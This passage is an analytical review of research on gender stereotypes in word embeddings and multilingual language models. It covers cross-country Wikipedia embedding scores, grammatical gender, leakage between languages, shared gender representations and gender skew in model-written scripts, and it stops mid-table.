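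Moderate agreement does little to undermine the overall relation if the errors in Napp's scores are unrelated to wealth. Random errors weaken a correlation, so the true relation would then probably be stronger than the one she found. Errors that lower the scores of poor countries in particular would be a more serious problem.

### Small corpora, translations and pronouns

Corpus size could produce such an error. With little text, an embedding's vectors are imprecise, which tends to hide real differences between male and female words and move scores toward zero. Richer countries have more internet users, so they tend to have more text online.

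When Kurpicz-Briki and Leoni did their research, English had 6.2 million Wikipedia articles and Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, had 3,695. Only one of their five tests on Romansh found a bias. Switzerland is one of the richest countries in the world, so poverty can't explain this result. The researchers suggest that the small amount of text and its narrow range of topics lead to less bias, but it is at least as likely that there was too little text for the tests to detect it.

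Napp's article describes no analysis that adjusts directly for corpus size. But she reports that her results stayed about the same when she kept only the largest contributors to Wikipedia, and again when she kept only the mostly rich members of the OECD. Both checks suggest that corpus size doesn't explain the whole relation. They don't show how much of it size does explain, because corpora also differ greatly in size within these groups.

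Translation is another source of error. Google Translate translated each word without a sentence around it, so it can choose the wrong meaning of a word like "novel", which can be a book or "new". Napp repeated the analysis with translations by ChatGPT and got similar results. This check can reveal mistakes specific to one program, but it doesn't solve the problem of words that have no good equivalent. Swedish, for instance, has no general word for "uncle", only separate words for a mother's brother and a father's brother.

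Pronouns can pull scores toward zero in some languages, including in the Bengali example. Six of the 16 gender words are pronouns ("he", "him", "his", "she", "her" and "hers"). Bengali uses the same pronouns for women and men, as do Turkish, Persian, Indonesian and Finnish. In these languages, the translated pronouns roughly cancel out, so only the other five words on each list can produce a difference. If those words alone gave a score of 0.040, the full lists would give about 0.025.

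This doesn't explain the contrast with the United States, because Bengali would score close to zero even without its pronouns. But many languages with gender-neutral pronouns belong to poorer and less individualistic countries, though Finnish is an exception, so pronouns could account for some of the overall relation. Napp's adjustments for language family and how much a language marks gender should remove part of this effect. Leaving the pronouns out would be a simple way to test for it.

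### How much grammatical gender matters

The best evidence on grammar comes from film subtitles. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (McCurdy and Serbetçi, 2020) used the same 5,700 subtitle documents in English, Dutch, German and Spanish. Because the content was the same, differences between the scores had to come from the languages, the translations or chance.

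In English (effect size 1.6) and Dutch (1.0), words for men were reliably closer to career words, and words for women to family words. The results for German (0.85) and Spanish were not statistically significant. Unlike English and Dutch, German and Spanish sort nouns into masculine and feminine.

McCurdy and Serbetçi then tested everyday objects whose grammatical gender differs between German and Spanish. The sun is feminine in German (*die Sonne*) and masculine in Spanish (*el sol*), and the moon is the other way round. In both languages, masculine objects were much closer to words for men, and feminine objects to words for women, with an effect size of 1.9. This pattern comes from grammar rather than stereotypes about the objects, since the same articles and adjective endings surround "moon" and "woman" in Spanish.

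Grammar also distorted the career–family test. The association vanished in both languages when only masculine nouns were counted, and it was stronger among feminine nouns. When the researchers reduced every word to its dictionary form, which removes most gender endings, the effect of grammar nearly disappeared. The career–family association became weaker in English and German too, perhaps because this step also turned every "she" in the English text into "he". The corpora were small, with fewer than three million words per language, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an effect of 1.9 in both languages is unlikely to be due to chance.

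Zhou and colleagues found a way to separate grammar from meaning. They took about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns from Spanish and calculated the direction $d_g$ in the embedding that best tells them apart. It predicted a noun's gender correctly 92% of the time in Spanish, and the same procedure reached 83% in French. They also calculated a direction $d$ from pairs such as *hombre* (man) and *mujer* (woman). Then they subtracted the part of the second direction that lies along the first:

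$$d_s = d - (d \cdot d_g)\, d_g$$

The cosine similarity between the two directions, $d_g$ and $d$, was 0.389. In a simplified two-dimensional example, $d_g$ is (1, 0) and $d$ is (0.389, 0.921). Their dot product is 0.389, and subtracting 0.389 times $d_g$ from $d$ leaves (0, 0.921), which has no grammatical part.

On the remaining direction, most Spanish words for objects such as maps and spoons lay near zero, as they should. But the feminine forms of job titles leaned further toward women than the masculine forms leaned toward men, and *abogado* (male lawyer) was closer to the English "lawyer" than *abogada* (female lawyer) was. Part of this may reflect a stereotype, but Spanish speakers often use the masculine form for lawyers in general, which would produce the same pattern.

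Such corrections are hard to apply to 70 languages. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, removed the grammatical signal while training embeddings, but needed language-specific software to analyse word forms. Napp instead made one adjustment for how strongly each language marks gender. This helps if grammar raises or lowers the scores of all gendered languages alike, but grammar's effect depends on which words on the translated lists happen to be masculine or feminine.

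### Italian and Swedish

In the Italian word lists that Kurpicz-Briki and Leoni used, five of the eight family words are masculine, including *genitori* (parents) and *matrimonio* (marriage), but only three of the career words are. Grammatical gender should therefore associate the family words with men, against the stereotype. Kurpicz-Briki and Leoni still found that men were associated with careers and women with family, both with names common in Italy (a probability of 0.019 that chance alone would produce such a result) and with names common in Italian-speaking Switzerland (0.001).

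They could not confirm it in Swedish. One explanation they offer is that 83% of mothers in Sweden work full-time, compared with about 35% in Italy. That explanation would contradict Napp's pattern, since Sweden is rich and highly individualistic.

The Swedish result is inconclusive. With a probability of 0.126, chance would produce such a score about one time in eight, which is too often to confirm an association but doesn't rule one out. The reported effect size was larger in Swedish (3.74) than in Italian (3.08 and 3.14), but none of these figures can be right, because the formula in the article can't give more than 2. The choice of names may also have affected the result, since Liam, Noah, Ebba and Wilma sound more like Swedish children than working adults.

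The other tests showed the reverse order. Swedish text associated men with both maths and science, while Italian text showed only a borderline association for maths and none for science. Kurpicz-Briki's earlier tests had found neither association in German or French, although Germany and France are rich countries. Reaction times from 34 countries also suggest a strong association in Sweden. People linked science with men more strongly there than in the United States, and Jordan had the scores most favourable to women, according to Scientific American's *Countries with Less Gender Equity Have More Women in STEM*. So Sweden may have a weak stereotype about careers and a strong one about science, a difference that a single score for each country would hide.

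### Beauty, talent and power

Napp later applied her method to another stereotype in *Gender differences in body dissatisfaction* (Napp, 2026). She measured how much closer "beauty" and "body" are to "woman" than to "man" in Wikipedia text, compared with "talent" and "strength". The association was stronger in richer countries (its correlation with GDP was 0.45). It was also stronger where teenage girls were more likely than boys to think themselves too fat.

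This extends the 2023 result but doesn't test it independently, because the embeddings come from the same Wikipedia source. Using lists of only one or two words also makes the scores less reliable. Another comparison in the same article is more useful because it doesn't rely on text. In an older survey of 25 countries, people in more developed countries associated the word "sexy" more strongly with women.

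Napp points out that stereotypes about power may follow a different pattern, with those that rank men above women being stronger in poorer, less individualistic countries. The English-language textbooks that Crawfurd and colleagues collected give this some support. Authors in Britain, the United States and Australia used "powerful" and "wise" more for men than for women, and authors in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa did so to an even greater degree.

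In the same textbooks, words for the home were most strongly associated with women in the poorest countries, which conflicts with Napp's main result. The books are all in English, so neither translation nor grammatical gender can have caused the difference between countries. But governments had approved most of the books from poorer countries for schools, while anyone can write a web page or edit Wikipedia.

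## Models trained on one language or on several

Most widely used language models learn from text in many languages. Such a model might keep each community's gender associations separate, blend them, or apply those of the best-represented community in every language. Researchers investigate this by comparing monolingual models, trained on one language, with multilingual models, trained on several.

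These studies compare languages, and a language only partly represents a country, as with Napp's scores. Florez's experiment with Peruvian and Mexican news seems to be the only one that trained models on newspapers from different countries. The models that researchers compare across languages were trained mainly on web pages or Wikipedia.

### Six models of the same design

Released models differ in size, design and training text, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of mixing languages. Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024), in *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, therefore trained five new monolingual models, one each in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, and a new multilingual model in all five languages. Each monolingual model had 2.6 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 52 billion tokens, which are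 words or pieces of words. The multilingual model was trained on about the same total, a fifth of it in each language. It had 2.8 billion parameters because its vocabulary was larger.

Most of the text came from web pages, with smaller amounts from Wikipedia, patents, parliamentary records and film subtitles. A collection of newspaper articles made up less than 0.2% of the English source material, although the web pages must contain some news too.

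Nie and colleagues tested the models on two English collections of stereotypes, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, which they translated into the other four languages with the program DeepL. CrowS-Pairs consists of 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one about a disadvantaged group and one about an advantaged group. In one pair, Shaniqua runs into "her old football friend" and John runs into "his". The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, minus 50. A score of 0 means no overall preference, and a score of 12 means the stereotyped sentence was more probable in 62% of pairs.

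The original scoring counts only the words that both sentences share, such as "old", "football" and "friend". Otherwise, John's sentence could score higher just because John is a common name. Nie and colleagues describe this method in one place and a comparison of whole-sentence probabilities in another, and it is unclear which they used for their results. The difference matters for gender because "he" is more common than "she" in many corpora.

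BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about short stories. In an invented example, a girl and a boy get their maths tests back, and the question is who is bad at maths. The possible answers are the girl, the boy and "can't tell". In the ambiguous version the story stops there, so "can't tell" is correct. In the other version, a further sentence settles the matter, for instance by stating that the boy failed. BBQ also asks the opposite question, who is good at maths. Its bias score is

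$$S = 2 \times \frac{\text{stereotyped answers}}{\text{answers that name a person}} - 1$$

If 60 of 100 such answers fit the stereotype, the score is 20%. The score is 100% if all of them do and −100% if none do. For ambiguous stories, the test multiplies the score by the share of wrong answers, so a model that usually answers "can't tell" scores close to zero.

On CrowS-Pairs, the multilingual model scored closer to zero than the monolingual models in all five languages. It also answered more BBQ questions correctly in each language. The gain came from the ambiguous stories, where it chose "can't tell" much more often. When the story contained the answer, it did somewhat worse than the monolingual models.

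These results average nine kinds of bias, including race, age and religion, so they may not hold for gender. On BBQ's gender questions, three larger models that Nie and colleagues included for comparison (Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral) gave answers that went against the stereotype at least as often as ones that fit it. When the story made the answer clear, their English scores ranged from −14% for Falcon to −31% for Mistral.

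These models probably did not learn the reverse of the usual stereotypes from the web. The scoring method may partly explain their results, because it adds up the log probabilities of all the words in an answer, which favours short answers whatever they mean. For models at this level, scores on the gender part of BBQ may depend more on how the options are worded than on what the models have learned about women and men.

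### Why weak learning can look like fairness

A model that guesses at random scores as perfectly unbiased on both CrowS-Pairs and BBQ. It prefers the stereotyped sentence in half the pairs of CrowS-Pairs, and when it names a person in BBQ, its answer fits the stereotype half the time. A model that always picks the girl, whether the question is about being good or bad at maths, also gets BBQ's unbiased score of zero. A low bias score is therefore evidence of less bias only if the model understands the sentences.

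Nie and colleagues tested the models' reading comprehension with Belebele, which has four options per question, so guessing would give 25%. The monolingual models scored between 32% and 35%. The multilingual model scored between 27% and 30%, lower than the monolingual model in every language. Nie and colleagues suggest that it lacked knowledge because it was trained on only a fifth as much text in each language. It could have picked up fewer stereotypes for the same reason.

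The better accuracy on BBQ doesn't rule this out. Half the stories are ambiguous, so a model that always answered "can't tell" would get 50% right, while random guessing would get 33%. The multilingual model got more of the ambiguous stories right and fewer of the rest, as it would if it had shifted toward "can't tell". Nie and colleagues call the model more conservative, and it may be, but a general preference for one of the answers would produce the same results.

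The experiment lacks a monolingual model trained on a fifth of the text, about 10 billion tokens. If that model also scored closer to zero, the result would be due mainly to the smaller amount of text rather than to mixing languages.

The tests are another weakness. Nie and colleagues cite an earlier review that found problems in 97% of CrowS-Pairs, but they kept it partly because many other researchers use it. Six people checked samples of the translations and found that most were good and kept the stereotype, but the Spanish checker saw no bias in 16 of 58 sentences. The stereotypes come from English-speaking regions, so a French model could appear less biased because it had learned different ones.

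### Measuring stereotype leakage

Stereotype leakage occurs when a model's output in one language reflects stereotypes held by speakers of another. Detecting it requires data on what speakers of each language believe, which CrowS-Pairs and BBQ don't provide. Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2025) collected such data for English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi in *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries*.

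In a survey conducted in four languages, current and former residents of the United States, Russia, China and India rated 30 social groups on 16 pairs of opposite traits, such as powerless and powerful or cold and warm, by moving a slider between −50 and 50. Participants were told to rate each group as their society sees it, rather than by their personal beliefs. Of 286 participants, 151 passed the attention and consistency checks, between 34 and 41 per language. The groups included men, women, housewives, single mothers and feminists, along with groups known mainly in one country.

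Cao and colleagues correlated the survey's trait ratings for each group between countries. A correlation of 1 means that people in both countries see the group the same way.

| Countries compared | Men | Women | Housewives | Feminists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Russia | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| US and China | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| US and India | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Russia and China | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
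| Russia and India | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| China and India | 0.78 | −0.21 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Participants in all four countries described men in much the same way, but their descriptions of women had little in common. This resembles Napp's finding that words for women vary more between countries' text than words for men do. With only 16 trait pairs, a correlation of −0.21 is indistinguishable from zero, and as few as five people may have rated a group in a given language. But the ratings of men agree closely despite the same limits, so random error is unlikely to explain the whole contrast.

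Next, Cao and colleagues measured how strongly three multilingual models associate each group with each trait. Two were Google models trained on about a hundred languages, mBERT on Wikipedia and mT5 on web pages. The third was GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT. For mT5, the researchers calculated how much mentioning a group raises the probability of a trait word. For mBERT, they calculated how far the model's internal numbers would have to move to make the trait the most likely word. They asked GPT-3.5 to pick one of two traits, or neither, as the theme of a story about the group, and repeated each question ten times.

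They then used a regression, a calculation that divides the credit for one set of numbers among several others. For a model's behaviour in Hindi, it is

$$M_{hi} = \alpha_{en} H_{en} + \alpha_{ru} H_{ru} + \alpha_{zh} H_{zh} + \alpha_{hi} H_{hi} + \beta L_{hi} + C$$

$M_{hi}$ contains the model's association scores in Hindi for each pair of group and trait. The four $H$ terms are the survey ratings from the United States, Russia, China and India. $L_{hi}$ contains the scores of a monolingual Hindi model, which stand for what a model would learn from Hindi text alone, and $C$ is a constant. The weight $\alpha_{en}$ measures how much the model's Hindi scores rise with the American ratings when the other terms are held fixed. If it is positive and statistically significant, Cao and colleagues count it as leakage from English to Hindi.

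Cao and colleagues tested three models for stereotypes leaking into each of four languages from each of the other three, 36 tests in all. They found leakage in 12: seven in GPT-3.5, three in mBERT and two in mT5. If nothing had leaked, about two positive results would be expected by chance. In GPT-3.5, stereotypes leaked from English into all three other languages, and from Russian and Hindi into English.

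Hindi received the most leakage, with four cases across the three models. Cao and colleagues suggest this is because the models had less Hindi text to learn from. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because English had three cases despite having by far the most text, and two of Hindi's four cases were barely significant (p-values of 0.047 and 0.048, with a threshold of 0.05).

### What the regression can miss

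The regression relies on the monolingual models to account for what a multilingual model learned from the receiving language itself. Cao and colleagues used versions of BERT, an older Google model, because it was the only design available in all four languages. BERT is a close match for mBERT but a poor one for GPT-3.5. If BERT misses a view that GPT-3.5 learned from Chinese text, and Americans share that view, the regression can attribute it to English. This might be one reason GPT-3.5 seems to show the most leakage. The Hindi and Russian versions of BERT were also reduced models, which could make leakage into those languages look larger.

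Survey errors can have a similar effect. Suppose people in India generally see single mothers as warm, but the few respondents who rated them happened to disagree. A model that learned the association from Hindi text would then match the American ratings better than the Indian ones, and the regression would falsely indicate leakage from English.

The most convincing cases involve groups that are unknown outside their own country. None of the American participants chose to rate VDV soldiers, a Russian military unit, yet in English GPT-3.5 associated them with being confident, traditional and threatening, as Russians do. The model must have learned this from something other than common American opinion, but the source could have been either English or Russian articles about the Russian army.

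The examples about women are less certain. GPT-3.5 in English linked housewives with warmth more strongly than the American ratings would suggest, possibly because of influence from Russian and Hindi. In Chinese and Hindi, it associated feminists with traits such as egoistic, threatening and cold, although Indian participants had described them as warm. Cao and colleagues trace these associations to English and, for Chinese, also to Russian. In English and Russian, the model also linked women more strongly with being religious, which matches the Indian ratings.

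Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test causes, because that would mean retraining the models without one of the languages. People also pass stereotypes to one another. About 39% of the Russian, Chinese and Indian participants said they used American social media. If Indians who read American posts write in Hindi about feminists, a model can learn an American view from Hindi text alone.

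### How an association could cross between languages

A multilingual model uses the same parameters for every language, so training on an English sentence changes some of the parameters it also uses for Hindi. If the English and Hindi words for "nurse" have similar vectors, a change that moves the English word closer to "woman" can do the same to the Hindi word. The size of this effect depends on how much of the model's representation of gender the languages share.

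In *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) examined how mBERT represents gender. They used short biographies from the web, about 256,000 in English, 43,000 in French and 47,000 in Spanish. They averaged the model's vectors for all the words in each biography, then trained a simple classifier to tell from these averages whether the person was a woman or a man.

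The classifiers worked almost as well in other languages as in their own. The English classifier was right on 99.3% of the English biographies, and the French classifier was right on 98.1% of the same biographies. The model therefore represents gender in at least partly the same way across languages.

Gonen and colleagues then tried to remove gender from the vectors. A classifier of this kind finds a direction that separates women from men. They subtracted the part of each vector that lies along this direction, as Zhou and colleagues had subtracted grammar from the gender direction in Spanish. One subtraction rarely removes all the gender information, so Gonen and colleagues trained a new classifier on what remained, subtracted its direction as well, and repeated this 100 times. The figures below show how often a newly trained classifier could still identify the gender afterwards.

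| Biographies in | Before removal | After removing English directions | After removing French directions | After removing Spanish directions | Always guessing "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3% | 53.7% | 97.6% | 98.1% | 53.7% |
| French | 97.8% | 95.1% | 71.4% | 94.9% | 71.5% |
| Spanish | 85.7% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 72.5% | 72.6% |

Removing a language's own gender directions left the classifier no better than always guessing "man", while removing another language's had almost no effect. An invented example with three numbers per biography shows how a French classifier could work on English biographies even though removing the French directions leaves their gender detectable. The first number carries gender in both languages, the second only in English and the third only in French. An English biography of a woman is (1, 1, 0) and one of a man is (−1, −1, 0), so a French classifier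 can tell them apart using the first number. Removing the French directions sets the first and third numbers to zero, leaving (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and a new classifier can still tell these apart using the second number.

Gonen and colleagues found that mBERT represents gender along a few strong directions that are largely similar across languages and many others that are specific to one language. A gender association could pass from one language to another through the shared directions, and the separate ones could let a language keep its own associations. The experiment doesn't show that either happens, because it concerns whether a text is about a woman or a man, which a biography can reveal through "she" or a feminine ending without any stereotype.

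*Multiple-Debias* (2026) reports that methods using several languages at once reduced mBERT's gender bias more than single-language methods, which gave inconsistent results in German and Spanish.

A model's associations with grammatical gender may also carry over between languages. Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024), in *What an Elegant Bridge*, had the model Mistral describe masculine and feminine nouns in ten languages and translated its adjectives into English. A classifier trained on nine of the languages then predicted the grammatical gender of nouns in the tenth from these adjectives. Its accuracy ranged from 48.8% in Hindi to 62.8% in Portuguese, where chance would give 50%. Mihaylov and Shtedritski conclude that the model has similar biases in different languages, but these figures suggest only a weak similarity. The figures also concern nouns such as "bridge", so they aren't direct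 evidence about women and men.

### From internal representation to output

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) follows stereotypes from the point where they can be detected inside a model to the answer it gives. The study covers three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2) and uses a version of BBQ in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish that includes gender identity and five other categories.

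These models process text in a series of steps called layers, each computing new vectors from the previous layer's vectors. The researchers trained a classifier at each layer to distinguish a story followed by its correct answer from the same story followed by the stereotyped answer. The classifiers worked best in the middle layers of all three models.

They also estimated how much each layer influences the answer by running a model on two versions of a story, for instance with and without the sentence that settles the question. The estimate for layer $\ell$ is

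$$\text{influence}(\ell) \approx g_\ell \cdot (a_\ell^{\text{with}} - a_\ell^{\text{without}})$$

where the two $a$ terms are the layer's vectors in the two runs and $g_\ell$ measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in that layer. Influence was greatest at the final layer. The two peaks lay between 36% and 53% of the model's depth apart. Some of this gap may come from the method, since a straight-line estimate is more accurate for layers close to the output. Still, it is a warning against assuming that the place where a stereotype is easiest to detect is the best place to remove it.

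The experiment most relevant to leakage tested individual features. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's vectors down into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. The gender features they could interpret fell into three groups: pronouns such as "he" and "her", nouns such as "women" and "girl", and family roles such as "mother". They switched off features one at a time and measured the change in bias on a separate set of stereotypes in English, Spanish and Dutch.

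A feature counted as independent of language if its effect varied little between languages compared with its average size (a ratio below 0.5). For example, hypothetical changes of −0.08, −0.10 and −0.12 in the three languages give a ratio of about 0.16, so the feature would qualify. Hypothetical changes of −0.15, +0.05 and −0.10 give a ratio of about 0.85, which is too high. Only 6% to 18% of the features qualified, depending on the model and the autoencoder. None had similar effects across social categories such as gender and age.

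The true share could be higher, because random error makes effects look more different than they are. Results from three related European languages are also weak evidence about Hindi or Chinese. But the result is consistent with the partly shared gender directions in mBERT, and it comes from much larger and more recent models. Switching off a feature sometimes increased the measured bias, so the features don't simply store stereotypes that developers could delete.

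### Sixteen stereotypes in 30 European languages

If models share part of their representation of gender across languages, they should have similar stereotypes in each. In *EuroGEST*, Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) tested 24 multilingual models in English and 29 other European languages. They started with 3,565 English sentences that illustrate 16 stereotypes, such as "women are neat" and "men are leaders", and translated the sentences with Google Translate.

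Many languages mark the speaker's gender in such sentences. "I am emotional" is *Som emotívny* in Slovak if a man says it and *Som emotívna* if a woman does. For sentences that don't mark gender, the researchers added "he said" or "she said", or the equivalent with "the man" and "the woman". They then calculated the average log probability per token of the masculine version, $\ell_m$, and of the feminine version, $\ell_f$, and combined them into a masculine rate:

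$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_m - \ell_f)}}$$

A rate of 0.5 means both versions are equally likely. (The formula printed in the article swaps the two versions, apparently by mistake.) If $\ell_m$ is −2.0 and $\ell_f$ is −2.2, the rate is about 0.55.

Models tend to prefer masculine forms, which are more common in text, so a rate above 0.5 isn't by itself evidence of a stereotype. Rowe and colleagues therefore divided the average rate for stereotypes about men by the average rate for stereotypes about women. A ratio above 1 indicates stereotyping. For example, averages of 0.60 and 0.50 give a ratio of 1.2.

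All the models showed stereotyping on average across the languages. They most strongly associated women with being beautiful, empathetic and neat, and men with being leaders, strong, tough and professional. Thirteen of the 16 stereotypes appeared consistently; the exceptions were that women are weak, that men are providers and that men are sexual. The models tended to associate sentences about sexuality with women instead, perhaps because so much text sexualises them.

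A few languages departed from the common pattern. Three models built for European languages (EuroLLM, Salamandra and Teuken) all ranked "men are professional" as especially masculine in Croatian. In Czech, all three placed "men are childish" on the feminine side, and in Slovenian they clearly associated weakness with women, which they did not do in most languages. Other exceptions appeared in only one model. EuroLLM ranked "men are strong" unusually low in Slovak, and Salamandra ranked "women are emotional" as the most feminine stereotype in Polish.

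An exception that appears in three models is more likely to come from the language than from one model's training, but it could still be an artefact of the test. Rowe and colleagues discarded poor translations and kept between 1,120 and 3,360 sentences per language, so the Croatian and Slovenian tests contain somewhat different sentences. Comparing only the sentences kept in every language would show whether the exceptions remain.

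Larger models stereotyped more. In the Qwen 2.5 family, most stereotypes became stronger as the models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and further training on instructions did not reliably reduce them. Models also tended to stereotype more in the languages they officially support than in those they had learned incidentally. Rowe and colleagues explain that stereotypes are complex patterns in text, which more capable models learn better. This strengthens the suspicion that Nie and colleagues' multilingual model scored well partly because it knew each language less well. None of the 24 models is current, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues in today's much more capable ones.

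The results may be similar across languages because Europeans write about women and men in much the same way, or because the models apply associations from the best-represented languages to the rest. EuroGEST can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't measure what people in each country believe. Its sentences were also originally written in English, so a stereotype found only in Hungary or Malta would not be in the test.

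*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) compares models with people on the gap between women and men in emotionality, a personality trait. Among people, the gap is 0.98 standard deviations in the United States, 0.47 in Japan and 0.41 in South Korea. When models trained mainly on English were prompted in other languages, they produced gaps two to five times as large as those among people in the matching country. The most extreme was Claude's gap of 2.04 in Korean.

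Leakage of American views alone can't explain a figure twice as high as the American one. Either the model also exaggerates the difference between women and men, or the human and model figures aren't fully comparable. The human figures come from people describing themselves, while the model's come from descriptions of imagined women and men. If those imagined people differ less from one another than real people do, the gap in standard deviations grows even if the averages stay the same.

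### Whether mixing both reduces bias and spreads it

Nie and colleagues found less bias in a model that mixes languages, while Cao and colleagues found that stereotypes move between languages in such models. Both findings can be true. Suppose English text links feminists with coldness at a strength of 0.6, while Hindi text links them weakly with warmth, at −0.2. A model that averages the two would have an association of 0.2 in both languages. The average distance from zero would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, so the model would look less biased, but it would now link feminists with coldness in Hindi, even though Hindi text links them with warmth.

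Nie and colleagues' multilingual model scored closer to zero than the monolingual model in each of the five languages. Averaging doesn't explain this result well, because blending the languages' associations should have produced scores near the average of the monolingual models, above the least biased of them. The most likely explanation is the multilingual model's weaker ability in each language, so the experiment is poor evidence that mixing languages removes stereotypes from a capable model.

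The evidence for leakage is somewhat better, since the survey, the shared gender directions and the language-independent features all suggest some exchange between languages. It is still unclear how much this exchange matters compared with what a model learns from each language separately. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same model produced different stereotypes in English and Swahili, and concludes that bias "transforms rather than transfers". Its examples concern race and migration, however, and English and Swahili web pages may differ more on those topics than on gender. Most of the features that Tumurchuluun and colleagues tested also had different effects in different languages.

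The stage of training may also matter. According to Nie and colleagues, Levy and colleagues found in 2023 that using several languages amplified bias more during fine-tuning for a particular task than during pretraining. Nie and colleagues tested only pretrained models, while GPT-3.5, which showed the most leakage, had been trained further on human feedback. That could explain some of the difference between the two studies.

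Researchers could test directly whether a model picks up stereotypes from a second language by training one model on Hindi text and another on the same Hindi text plus English, then comparing both with what people in India and the United States believe. Both models would get the same amount of Hindi, so neither would seem less biased just because it had learned Hindi less well, and any American association that appeared only in the second model would have come from the English text. The same design would work for two countries that share a language, such as Peru and Mexico, using newspapers from each.

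## Gender roles in four countries and in the media that models write

Many tests of multilingual models have them choose between ready-made sentences or answers, but people also use models to write scripts, stories and articles. A model may answer a question about gender roles one way and cast its characters another. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, compared models' answers with their writing for India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. The researchers, most of them at the World Bank, asked people in each country who performs 22 roles. They then asked eight language models about the same roles directly and had them write scripts or stories involving those roles. The direct answers were close to the survey, but the scripts contained many more men, especially in Hindi and Yoruba. These scripts were for videos,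 podcasts and films, not for news.

### What 695 people answered

Kazemi and colleagues used Facebook advertisements to recruit 205 people in India, 260 in Kenya, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States. They asked participants who, in their country, most often does each of 12 jobs, such as engineer and cook, and 10 household activities, such as caring for the elderly. They scored the answers −2 for "almost always men", −1 for "most often men", 0 for "equally", +1 for "most often women" and +2 for "almost always women". A country's score for each job or activity is the average, excluding "don't know" answers.

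Americans in the survey saw secretaries as mostly women, while Indians saw them as mostly men. Indians also saw waiting tables as men's work, while people in the other three countries saw it as roughly balanced. People in all four countries associated engineering with men and care of the elderly with women. An invented example for secretaries shows how answers are averaged on a scale from −2 ("almost always men") to +2 ("almost always women"). If three of ten Indians choose "almost always men", three "most often men", two "equally", one "most often women" and one "don't know", the nine answers that count add up to −8, and the average is −0.89. If six of ten Americans choose "almost always women", three "most often women" and one "equally", the average is +1.5.

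Thirty people is a very small sample, but the American answers correlated at 0.95 with official figures on who does each job. The answers are reliable enough to show that secretaries are mostly women, but not to measure small differences between countries. In India, the correlation was 0.89 for five formal jobs and only 0.42 for all twelve. Kazemi and colleagues attribute this to official statistics that miss many women in informal work. They had no comparable job statistics for Kenya or Nigeria. Facebook users in India, Kenya and Nigeria also tend to be younger, more urban and more educated than the population, so older or rural people might have answered differently.

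### Asking a model and having it write

The eight models were GPT-5.1, three general versions of Llama, Mistral Small and three models adapted to India, Kenya or Nigeria. The direct question was who typically performs the role in the named country. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, converted each reply to the survey's scale.

The writing requests never mentioned gender. One asked for a short video script featuring an American who works as a doctor. GPT-4o-mini identified the main character's gender and scored a man as −2, a woman as +2, and a group or an unclear case as 0. If ten scripts about secretaries featured five women, three men and two people of unclear gender, the average score would be +0.4.

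The five general models' direct answers had an average correlation of 0.81 with the local survey. Part of this match comes from similarities between the countries. All four associate engineers with men and care of the elderly with women, so a model that gave American answers for every country would still get the direction right on both. A stricter test would be whether the answers about India fit the Indian survey better than the American one.

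In the scripts, the average score moved 0.72 points toward men, and the correlation with the survey fell by about 0.23. The general models put men's share at 44% on average in their direct answers and 66% in their scripts. The role averages for all eight models work out at 60%. Three other ways of scoring the direct answers gave a shift of between 0.42 and 0.58 points. Reducing the direct answers to the same three values as the scripts gave a shift of 0.54, which was only borderline significant.

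The shift also varied greatly between roles. These are the averages for all eight models, with the household activities first:

| Role | Direct answers | Scripts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | +1.57 | −0.01 | −1.58 |
| Playing with children | +1.31 | −0.52 | −1.83 |
| Cook | +1.16 | −0.94 | −2.10 |
| Secretary | +0.94 | +0.51 | −0.43 |
| Engineer | −1.27 | −1.05 | +0.22 |
| Medical doctor | −0.81 | −0.33 | +0.48 |
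| Legislator | −1.44 | −0.66 | +0.78 |

The scripts about secretaries shifted toward men but still featured more women. These results are averaged across all four countries, but in India, more male secretaries would bring the scripts closer to what people there reported.

Fifteen of the 22 roles moved toward men and seven toward women. According to Kazemi and colleagues, those seven were already so male in the direct answers that they had little room to move further. This explains why engineers didn't become more male, but not why legislators became so much less male. The scripts seem to have pulled most roles toward the middle and moved the average toward men.

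The scale itself could cause some of the pull toward the middle, because it treats "most often women" as 75% women. Suppose a model uses that phrase for a role that is 60% women, and then makes 60% of the characters in that role women. Its direct answer scores +1 and its scripts score +0.4, although both describe the same share. The same effect would raise the scores of men's roles, so it can't explain the overall shift in the average from +0.24 to −0.40, which goes past the middle.

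The role of cook shifted the most, but this result is doubtful. The direct question gave only the word "cook", which a model could take to mean someone who makes the family's dinner, while the writing request presented it as an occupation. Home cooks and professional cooks may differ in gender within the same country. The Yoruba translation also confused cooks with police officers, as Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge.

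### Local languages and English

The models wrote about far more men in some languages than in others. The table below converts each score to men's share as a percentage, counting unclear cases as half male and half female.

| Country and language | Men in direct answers | Men in scripts | Shift toward men |
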